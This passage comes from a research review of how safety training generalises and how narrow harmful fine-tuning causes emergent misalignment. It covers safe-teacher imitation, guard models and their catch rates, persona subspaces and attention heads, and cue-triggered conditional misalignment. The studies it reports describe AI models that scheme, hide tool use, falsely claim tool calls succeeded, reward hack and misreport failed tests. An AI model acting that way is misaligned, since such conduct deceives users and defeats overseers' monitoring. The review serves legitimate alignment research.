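Its steepest slope is 1/(1 − *a*). The unsafe response is steepest at *q* = 0, where its slope is *a*/(1 − *a*²), so the ratio of the two Lipschitz constants is (1 + *a*)/*a*. This ratio is 11 for *a* = 0.1 and 6 for *a* = 0.2. The true ratio is therefore well above the bound, and safety is harder by this measure even where the bound falls below 1.

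However, the same example shows a weakness in the measure. For *a* = 0.1, the safe response rises from 0 to 0.1 as *q* increases from 0 to 0.09, then stays at 0.1 for every larger *q*. The unsafe response rises slowly from 0 to about 0.05 over the whole range. So the safe response is constant for 91 percent of the possible weights, which makes it easy to learn there. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) makes the general point that a single pair of inputs can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function barely changes anywhere else.

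Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in for generalization, so they also estimated it in randomly generated systems and trained networks to see whether the difference mattered in practice. The estimated ratio was consistently above 1, including in systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Experiments with controllers, drones and a language model

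In each experiment, a student network learned to imitate either a safe teacher, which took risks into account, or an unsafe one, which ignored them. The student trained on some tasks and was then tested on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues compared how closely each student matched its own teacher. Comparing rewards would have been misleading, because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable.

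| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids forbidden areas) | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (withstands wind) | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

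For the controllers and quadcopters, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. On unseen control tasks, the safe teacher's student typically missed by about 63 percent of the size of its teacher's action, and the unsafe teacher's student by about 6 percent. On seen tasks, both missed by less than 2 percent.

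Training on more tasks didn't close the gap between the safe and unsafe teachers. In another version of the control experiment, the student learned the map from Q to K directly from 64,000 training tasks. Its error on new tasks was 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the unsafe one. The gap narrowed in larger systems, from a factor of 89 with ten dimensions to 31 with twenty. With twenty dimensions, the safe map was also harder to fit on the training tasks, so not all of the difficulty came from generalization.

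The quadcopter is a simulated drone that must fly to a target. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes, and the other can handle the worst-case wind up to a set strength. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and then flew to ten others. The cubes stayed in the same places, but the students' input contained only the drone's state and the target. If no training flight had gone around a particular cube, the student had no information about it. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing information rather than a complicated relationship between the target and the safe route. The wind experiment doesn't have this problem, and its gap was slightly larger.

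The language-model experiment is the one most similar to the coding agent. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned from GPT-5.2 how to create and update records in customer-management software. The safe teacher's prompt contained seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. When the Llama model moved to unseen tasks, the percentage of its actions that differed from the teacher's rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and 1.2 with the unsafe one.

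This difference is suggestive but hard to interpret. The student had to infer the seven rules from 24 training tasks, while the unsafe teacher's student had no hidden rules to infer. Giving the student the rules, or training it on documents that explain them, might narrow the gap considerably. The experiment also tested only six unseen tasks, and a larger model might already know that an obviously fake email address calls for a warning.

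An action also counted as correct only if its text matched the teacher's exactly. The safe teacher needed about 14 percent more actions than the unsafe one for the same jobs, because the rules required extra steps such as warnings. A student that gave the right warning in different words would get no credit for it, and copying a warning's wording is probably harder on an unfamiliar task. The score therefore measures imitation better than safety, since a student could match nearly every action and still omit a crucial warning.

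### Beyond imitation

All of these students learned by imitation, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which produced the gains from health conversations. There is some evidence of a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to treat simulated diabetes patients, using eight algorithms that limit risk during training. Policies that met the safety limits for the training patients often violated them for new patients. However, the new patients differed only in their bodies, and the task stayed the same. The result also doesn't show that safety transfers worse than skill, since a policy that controls blood sugar badly fails at both.

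Other work shows considerable transfer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, from Microsoft, used reinforcement learning on comparisons between whole attempts to train three models to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. This cut harmful behaviour by up to 50 percent on kinds of test not used in training, with no loss on harmless tasks. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences for agents using only 55 file-system tasks, then tested them on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 41 to 63 percent of the time. One defence cut this to between 16 and 34 percent, and the paper's own method did better still in nearly every case.

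These results are compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues, who argue that safety transfers less well than skill, not that it fails to transfer. They do count against the pessimistic view that training on a limited set of tasks can't produce useful safety elsewhere. Both successful methods also did something other than copy safe actions. The Microsoft models made an explicit check before acting, and that check may transfer to a new task more easily than the action itself.

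### When the rule stays the same

The safe action can vary greatly between tasks even when the rule behind it stays the same. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They tried to learn such a rule from an expert's behaviour, given the reward for each task. If the expert avoided behaviour that would have earned more reward, the rule probably forbids it.

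With one task, this method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls the learner couldn't see. A network trained on one route inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Combining the outputs of ten networks, each trained on one route, did no better. A single network trained on all ten routes approximately recovered the maze.

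Here variety helped because every task had the same walls. The learner also had to learn only where the walls were, not how each task maps to a safe route, because a separate procedure then found a good route for each task. Slutzky and colleagues similarly propose looking for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. A shared feature for "matches the evidence" could do this for honesty, because the standard stays the same even though the honest report differs from job to job.

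The maze result is only an encouraging analogy for language models, because they don't come with a known reward for each task and a procedure that reliably obeys the learned rule. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the learner also needs demonstrations from experts who give up some reward to obey the rule, or it can't identify the rule exactly. For example, if a wall isn't on any expert's preferred route, the learner can't detect it from the demonstrations.

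### Variety in guard models

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether combining varied safety data helps more than the separate benefits of each kind added together, though it does so for guard models, which read a conversation and flag it if the assistant has behaved badly. The researchers trained guard models on ordinary safe and harmful conversations and deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations, then measured what share of the bad conversations it caught.

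A guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91 percent of the familiar kind of bad conversation, but averaged 31 percent across the seven unfamiliar kinds. (The paper's headline figure of 39 percent includes the familiar kind.) One unfamiliar kind includes conversations that closely resemble the coding agent's situation, where the assistant calls a tool, gets an error, and tells the user the call succeeded. It also includes conversations where the assistant pretends to have tools that don't exist. The guard caught 0.6 percent of the conversations in this category.

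Adding the missing failures to the training data one kind at a time often helped with the others, but some kinds are similar, so training on one kind of tool deception naturally helps with another. To separate the effect of this similarity from that of variety, Feng and colleagues took each kind of failure and compared two ways of training guards on the other six. In the first, six guards each trained on one kind, and a conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it. In the second, one guard trained on all six. Both methods cover the same failures, so an advantage for the single guard suggests that it learned something from the combination that none of the separate guards had learned.

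The table shows the percentage caught by guards based on Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows how many of six base models, including Gemma 2 9B, did better with one guard than with six.

| Unfamiliar failure | No added data | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six | Base models where one guard did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 | 6 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 | 4 |
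| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 2 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 | 1 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 | 0 |

Training a single guard on the combined data clearly helped it recognise scheming, where the assistant plans harm and tries to avoid detection. Every base model improved, by 5 to 34 percentage points. The guard may have learned a more general feature for concealment, which several of the other failures also involve, though nobody has checked its activations. The scheming examples are unusually explicit because the assistant writes out its harmful plan before answering. A guard that recognises them might miss a model that doesn't write out its plans.

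For the other failures, the benefit was inconsistent, and for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) a single guard trained on the combined data usually did worse than separate guards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because each of the six separate guards can flag 1 percent of safe conversations, so together they may raise up to six times as many false alarms. Matching the false alarm rates would probably erase some of the small losses, such as the drop from 90.7 to 88.5 percent, and would make the scheming result more impressive.

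More varied training probably doesn't always help. With the largest Gemma model, a guard trained on all six other types of failure caught 49.4 percent of jailbreaks, while a guard with none of the added data caught 49.5 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. They also added detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data, which raised the average catch rate for the seven unfamiliar types of failure from 31 to 39 percent. But the combined system also flagged 98 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from its training data.

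Detecting bad behaviour is a different task from behaving well. A guard only has to recognise a failure in a finished conversation, whereas an agent has to notice the risk while it works and change its action in response. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that the agents it tested had near-perfect knowledge of risks described in the abstract. Yet even when they could identify the risk in a specific sequence of actions, they usually took the risky action when placed in the same situation, and they passed only 13.3 percent of the tests on average.

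We therefore can't tell from Feng and colleagues' results whether varied training would make the coding agent more honest. The results are more relevant to whether a second model would catch the agent's false report before the user relied on it. Even the Gemma 2 9B guard trained on six other kinds of failure missed about 69 percent of false claims about tools.

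## How shared features spread a narrow failure

Bad behaviour can carry over from training much further than anyone intended, even though good behaviour often fails to carry over. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not told about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

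It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 study by Nadaf. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each depends on the study's questions, its judge and its threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

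As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to produce it. In the control, the code implies that the assistant is helping a teacher, whereas in the original dataset it implies that the assistant is quietly endangering its user.

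Training on flawed data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of wrong answers caused a similar degree of misalignment, and more than the insecure code did. Training on reward hacking can have the same effect, so a coding agent rewarded for hiding failed tests might also become less trustworthy about medicine.

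However, the effect is less dependable than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently across repeated training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data could change the outcome.

### How many bad examples it takes

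A few hundred examples of bad advice can be enough to make a model misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples, about 295, produced a slightly higher rate than training on the full set. Training on 1 percent, about 59, produced little misalignment.

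They then repeated the 59 examples until the model had received as many training updates as with the full set. The result depended on which 59 they chose. They had used gradients to estimate how strongly training on each example would push the model towards misaligned answers, then ranked the examples by that estimate. The top 59 restored most of the misalignment, while the bottom 59 barely raised it. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter more than the number of distinct examples, at least within one domain.

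Some of this difference may come from how well the model learns the narrow behaviour from each set. When Paulo and colleagues trained on the least influential fifth of the examples, the model also gave bad advice less often in the trained domain, slightly under 80 percent of the time instead of about 95. Removing examples by their influence changed the misalignment rate more than removing them by a safety classifier's scores, so the ranking reflects more than how harmful each piece of advice looks.

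### Two explanations

According to the persona explanation, training data is evidence about which character the model should play. A careful assistant would rarely write insecure code without being asked, so examples of such code are evidence for a careless or malicious character. The model uses the same representation of its character in every domain, so changing that representation affects its behaviour in all of them.

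Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is careful, and that a careful assistant inserts a flaw 1 percent of the time and a reckless one 50 percent. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of recklessness by 50. After one example, the probability that the assistant is reckless is 50/149, or 34 percent, and after two it is 96 percent. If the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant provide it equally often, so the odds don't change. This calculation shows why the educational control would work, though fine-tuning doesn't literally perform it.

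Under the accumulation explanation, a narrow failure can spread without any change in the model's character, because fine-tuning changes whatever weights reduce the error on the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its tendency to write flawed code is *a* + *b*, while its tendency to give harmful answers in chat is *b* alone. If both weights start at zero and gradient descent has to raise *a* + *b* to 1, it raises each weight to 0.5. The model becomes more likely to give harmful answers in chat, even though raising *a* alone would have been enough for the coding task.

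Because the request for teaching material changes which features are active while the model learns, this explanation can also account for the educational control, though less naturally. Both explanations involve shared features, but in one the feature that matters represents a character, while in the other the narrow task and the other behaviour merely happen to depend on some of the same weights.

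Training generalizes broadly only if it doesn't settle on a narrow solution that also fits the data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable solution, with a lower training loss, than a tendency limited to the training domain. They could still produce the narrow version by penalizing changes to the model's other outputs. The simplicity bias that is supposed to make good values generalize may therefore also cause broad misalignment.

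### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a shared persona in Qwen2.5 14B, a chat model, before training it on anything harmful. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The words were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf took the four directions that best captured these differences and used them to define a subspace, the set of all their combinations.

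To compare two such subspaces, write the directions of each, at right angles and with length 1, as the columns of matrices U and V. Then

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

which is 1 for identical subspaces and, in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space, about 0.0008 for random ones. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, or 657 times the random level.

That multiple is weak evidence, because random subspaces are a low baseline. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. There is better evidence that Nadaf found something about character, since the shared persona subspace overlapped little with the ones for style (0.182) and topic (0.097).

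Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, replacing each activation *h* with *h* − UUᵀ*h*. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model while it answered questions.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
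| Never fine-tuned, persona subspace added | Up to 45.4% |

These results are strong, especially since Nadaf fixed the subspace before the harmful training and adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. Timing mattered a great deal, though, because removing the subspace after the harmful training cut misalignment by only 36 percent. The trained model probably had other ways of expressing the behaviour.

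The main difficulty is that removing the subspace during training also removed the narrow behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's tendency to give the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0, while Nadaf had required a drop of no more than 0.05. If the model never learned to give bad advice, there was nothing to spread, and neither explanation would predict broad misalignment. The subspace might carry a general tendency to be reckless, of which bad advice is one part, or it might be necessary for representing any bad character. The narrow and broad scores also come from the same alignment judge, so the loss of the narrow behaviour is not really a separate measurement.

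Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the educational control in the model's answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with between 4.5 and 8.0 percent after training on the educational version, so the order was, if anything, reversed. A more sensitive measurement did show the expected difference. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers, and insecure code shifted it further than educational code for 69 percent of 75 groups of questions. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the shift the two had in common, and a first step on harmless chat data pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code.

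Nadaf concludes that the persona explanation fits the results better overall, partly because of an experiment that spread harmful data over several domains, but still attributes most of the movement under any fine-tuning to accumulation. That seems a fair reading, though the study covers only one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method. The study's best evidence for a persona is that the same subspace could both prevent and produce misalignment. Its case is weakest on the comparison between insecure and educational code, which was the original reason for suspecting a persona.

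### Several personas or one

Other evidence supports the idea that models have features that represent characters, but suggests that there are several. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to get a model to drop its restrictions. It also weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant.

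Researchers selected about 30 features per model and pushed the model's activations along each one. A fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The most effective feature, which normally activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three most effective features each produced a different kind of misalignment, such as declarations of world domination or rigid views about gender. Features that strongly induced misalignment could not always be used to reduce it in a model that was already misaligned.

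Domingues and colleagues found similar variety in behaviour. Their benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It leaves out items from the domain of the fine-tuning data and compares nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless one that has the same prompts. It reports each shift in behaviour as the increase in misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible.

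Eight models were fine-tuned on each of 13 harmful datasets. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across the models on those questions, but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong answers in mathematics also produced a rate of zero, but shifted deception by 0.31. If harmful training always activated one evil persona, the models' patterns of misbehaviour should be more alike.

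Deception is the most relevant of these behaviours to the coding agent. It shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets and was among the behaviours that the eight standard questions predicted worst. Gemma 4 31B had an average shift of only 0.079 across all behaviours, but 0.425 for deception. This shift is easy to overstate, because the models already scored as deceptive on 46 to 70 percent of the items before fine-tuning. From a starting rate of 60 percent, a shift of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77 percent. A developer who tested only the eight standard questions could still miss this shift.

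Some of the measured misbehaviour may reflect lost ability. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but its scores on ordinary ability tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points. Qwen3.8 27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method didn't reach the parts of its unusual architecture that carry information between words. Each result came from a single training run.

Harmful fine-tuning may also change what a model represents as true, as well as the character it plays. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares it with training a model to imitate particular characters. Imitation training produced fluent characters but changed surprisingly little in the model's internal representation of which statements are true. Emergent misalignment shifted that representation well beyond the harmful domain. This is a more serious problem for honesty than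 a bad role, because a model that no longer cleanly separates true statements from false ones might misreport failed tests whatever persona it plays.

### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, by how much each moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would be about 0.001.

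Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment considerably:

| Training data | Fine-tuned copy | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir took the outputs of the three shared heads in one copy, put them into another copy, and measured how strongly the second copy preferred misaligned answers. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59 to 119 percent of the effect of the second copy's own heads.

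This is good evidence that three narrow kinds of training changed the same parts of a model in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether those parts represent a character. The accumulation explanation also predicts shared heads if the three tasks depend on the same weights, and all three tasks consist of giving bad advice. The replacement test also used only nine questions. Heads that strongly affect advice of any kind may rank highly for all three copies, although replacing the medical copy's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice hardly changed its preferences.

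### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads mostly to prompts that resemble the training data, as one would expect of any learned behaviour. They took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and recorded the original model's activations for each. They then measured how far each prompt was from the training data:

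distance = 1 − cos(activation for the prompt, average activation for the training prompts)

After harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the team averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. For the three advice datasets, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this confound and still showed the pattern.

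The team also tested the effect of format by rewriting bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5 percent across all the comparisons. Betley's questions are conversational, so this is consistent with misalignment spreading more easily between similar formats.

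The shared directions may not explain every case of misalignment from narrow training. Nadaf found that training on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted models' activations in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes, but all three datasets consist of advice. In one of the models that Li, Dai and colleagues tested, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 percent. Low cosine similarity alone can be misleading, as with the truth probes, but the failed removal is stronger evidence that the two datasets cause misalignment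 through different directions.

The paper also rejects the idea of a general evil persona. When the researchers simply told models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relationship to distance from the training data. This shows that harmful fine-tuning differs from an instruction to be evil, but fine-tuning could still make a persona more likely in some contexts than in others. Both explanations could be correct if a persona is what spreads and similarity to the training data affects where it appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that fit this combination, because they seem aligned until the prompt resembles their harmful training data.

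In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared two of the ways a prompt can be similar to training data, by sharing its domain or its task. They built harmful datasets for every combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment generally spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same domain. A model trained on bad medical tutoring is therefore likely to be a bad tutor in finance too, but may be safer when it summarises a medical article. For the coding agent, the most dangerous training data may be false reports on any subject rather than bad code.

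Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks, where one answer to each question counted as aligned and another as misaligned. The better the model had learned a task, the further misalignment in that task spread to other domains. They suggest that the model uses computations shared across domains for well-learned tasks and separate habits for poorly learned ones. This is what we would expect if shared features spread failures, but the experiment covered only six tasks and the team didn't examine the computations directly.

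Good behaviour spread even more easily in their language models. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples from almost any single combination of domain and task reduced misalignment to nearly zero. The good behaviour may have spread through the same shared features, but these models had already had extensive safety training, and the good examples may simply have restored its effects.

### What happens during training

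If a narrow solution exists, a different training schedule might lead to it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the financial data better also behaved better elsewhere. With more than 200 test questions, the largest advantage in behavior for such a run was only about 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. In most cases, the more closely a model fitted the harmful data, the more misaligned it became.

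Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. In their experiments, broad misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training early could often prevent it. The two findings may be compatible, since the training loss can keep falling a little after a model has essentially learned a task. But the experiments used different models, and a developer can't assume that a safe stopping point exists.

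Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The main directions of change on the training prompts could reconstruct most of the change on the test prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. At a middle layer, the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly they changed. The researchers suggest that a model generalizes too far when its training examples aren't diverse enough to show where a behaviour should stop. Google DeepMind's model that asked for clarification about everything failed in the same way, even though its training data contained nothing harmful.

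They also trained on human-written chemistry answers from a website where users vote on them. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. This resembles the drift that Hunter and colleagues found and is closer to accumulation than to a change of persona.

### Where the shared persona comes from

Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a finished chat model, so it could have come from pretraining or from the later training that made the model an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide evidence for pretraining. They looked for directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour in copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine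 similarity of only about 0.3 with the final versions but could still steer the finished chat model. The humour direction developed much more slowly than the evil one.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and often found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The cause could be the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing. The chemistry experiment is evidence for the form, since people wrote those answers and they still caused misalignment.

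None of this shows that the breadth of pretraining created the shared persona. Even when a direction appears after 0.22 percent of pretraining, the model has already trained on billions of words of varied text. Two studies changed the content of the pretraining data but not its variety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models whose pretraining data differed in how it discussed AI, and all four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues varied the share of misaligned answers in their small model's pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent. For the hardest task, the later spread to other domains rose from about 7 to 15 percent, while for the easiest task it hardly changed.

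Breadth could still matter, much as in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory of truth directions. A single feature representing the kind of author would help a model predict text in several domains only if authors' traits persisted across those domains. One could test this by pretraining small models on equal amounts of text by invented authors, varying the number of domains and whether an author who is careful in one domain is careful in the others. If the persona explanation is right, the effects of the same narrow harmful fine-tuning should spread furthest in the models pretrained on many domains with consistent authors.

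## What happens when harmful data is diluted or spread across domains

Most of the harmful datasets described so far covered one subject and contained only harmful examples. Real training data is more varied. Suppose a company accidentally trains a model on 1,000 false medical answers. It could dilute them by adding 9,000 honest answers on other subjects. A dataset with the harmful data spread across domains would instead have 250 false answers each in medicine, law, finance and programming. Both datasets are more varied than the original, but only the diluted one adds honest examples.

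### Adding good data to bad

Good data can reduce the misalignment that harmful data causes, but it doesn't always remove it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of good data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to alignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed that good data cleans up a model's answers to the standard questions. But when they changed the questions to resemble the harmful training data, the misalignment often came back.

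In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data. The researchers then asked the models two versions of each of the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, an ordinary one and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

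When poisonous recipes made up 20 percent of the training mix, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. For GPT-4.1, the paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions in any mix, but its appendix shows some even with 10 percent poisonous recipes.

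A second experiment mixed the insecure code from the original work with ordinary helpful chat. This time the cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
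| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who used only the standard questions would see almost nothing wrong with a model trained on data that was 90 percent insecure code. When the cue was present, cutting the insecure code to 20 percent of the data barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained even at 5 percent insecure code. Other cues also triggered misalignment, though a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

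Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its context-specific ones. Suppose *g* is a general tendency to misbehave and *c* is an extra tendency that applies only around code. Training on insecure code pushes *g* + *c* towards 1, and training on good chat pushes *g* towards 0. As in the earlier example with two weights, both start at zero, and training on the code alone raises each to 0.5, so the model also misbehaves in chat. Training on the mix ends with *g* = 0 and *c* = 1. The model then behaves well in chat but still misbehaves around code, and more good chat can't reduce *c* because *c* has no effect on chat.

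In this example, only examples of good code would reduce *c*. The recipe data had the same gap, since it included no safe fish recipes.

### Good data afterwards, and good data of the right kind

The order of training seems to matter. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good chat examples. After all 10,000, misaligned answers were close to zero without the coding cue and 0.41 percent with it, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, nearly all of them to two of the eight questions. The paper presents this as a failure to remove the misalignment. Some did remain, but the later training removed almost all of it.

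The two-tendency example would predict a worse result than this, because later chat training should reduce *g* from 0.5 to 0 but leave *c* at 0.5. The chat examples must therefore also have weakened the tendency tied to code. In a mix, the insecure code keeps reinforcing that tendency until training ends, which may be why the mix with only 20 percent insecure code did so much worse than training on good data after the insecure code.

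Good chat data may improve a model's behavior less when the model acts as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. The training removed the misalignment on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of it remained on evaluations where the model worked as an agent. A coding agent's false report about two failed tests is an example of behavior in the agent setting.

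Mixing in chat data can also fail to prevent misalignment in ordinary conversation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) added unrelated chat data to training sets of bad financial, medical and sports advice. Misalignment fell only slightly, and the subject of the advice affected it far more than the mixing did.

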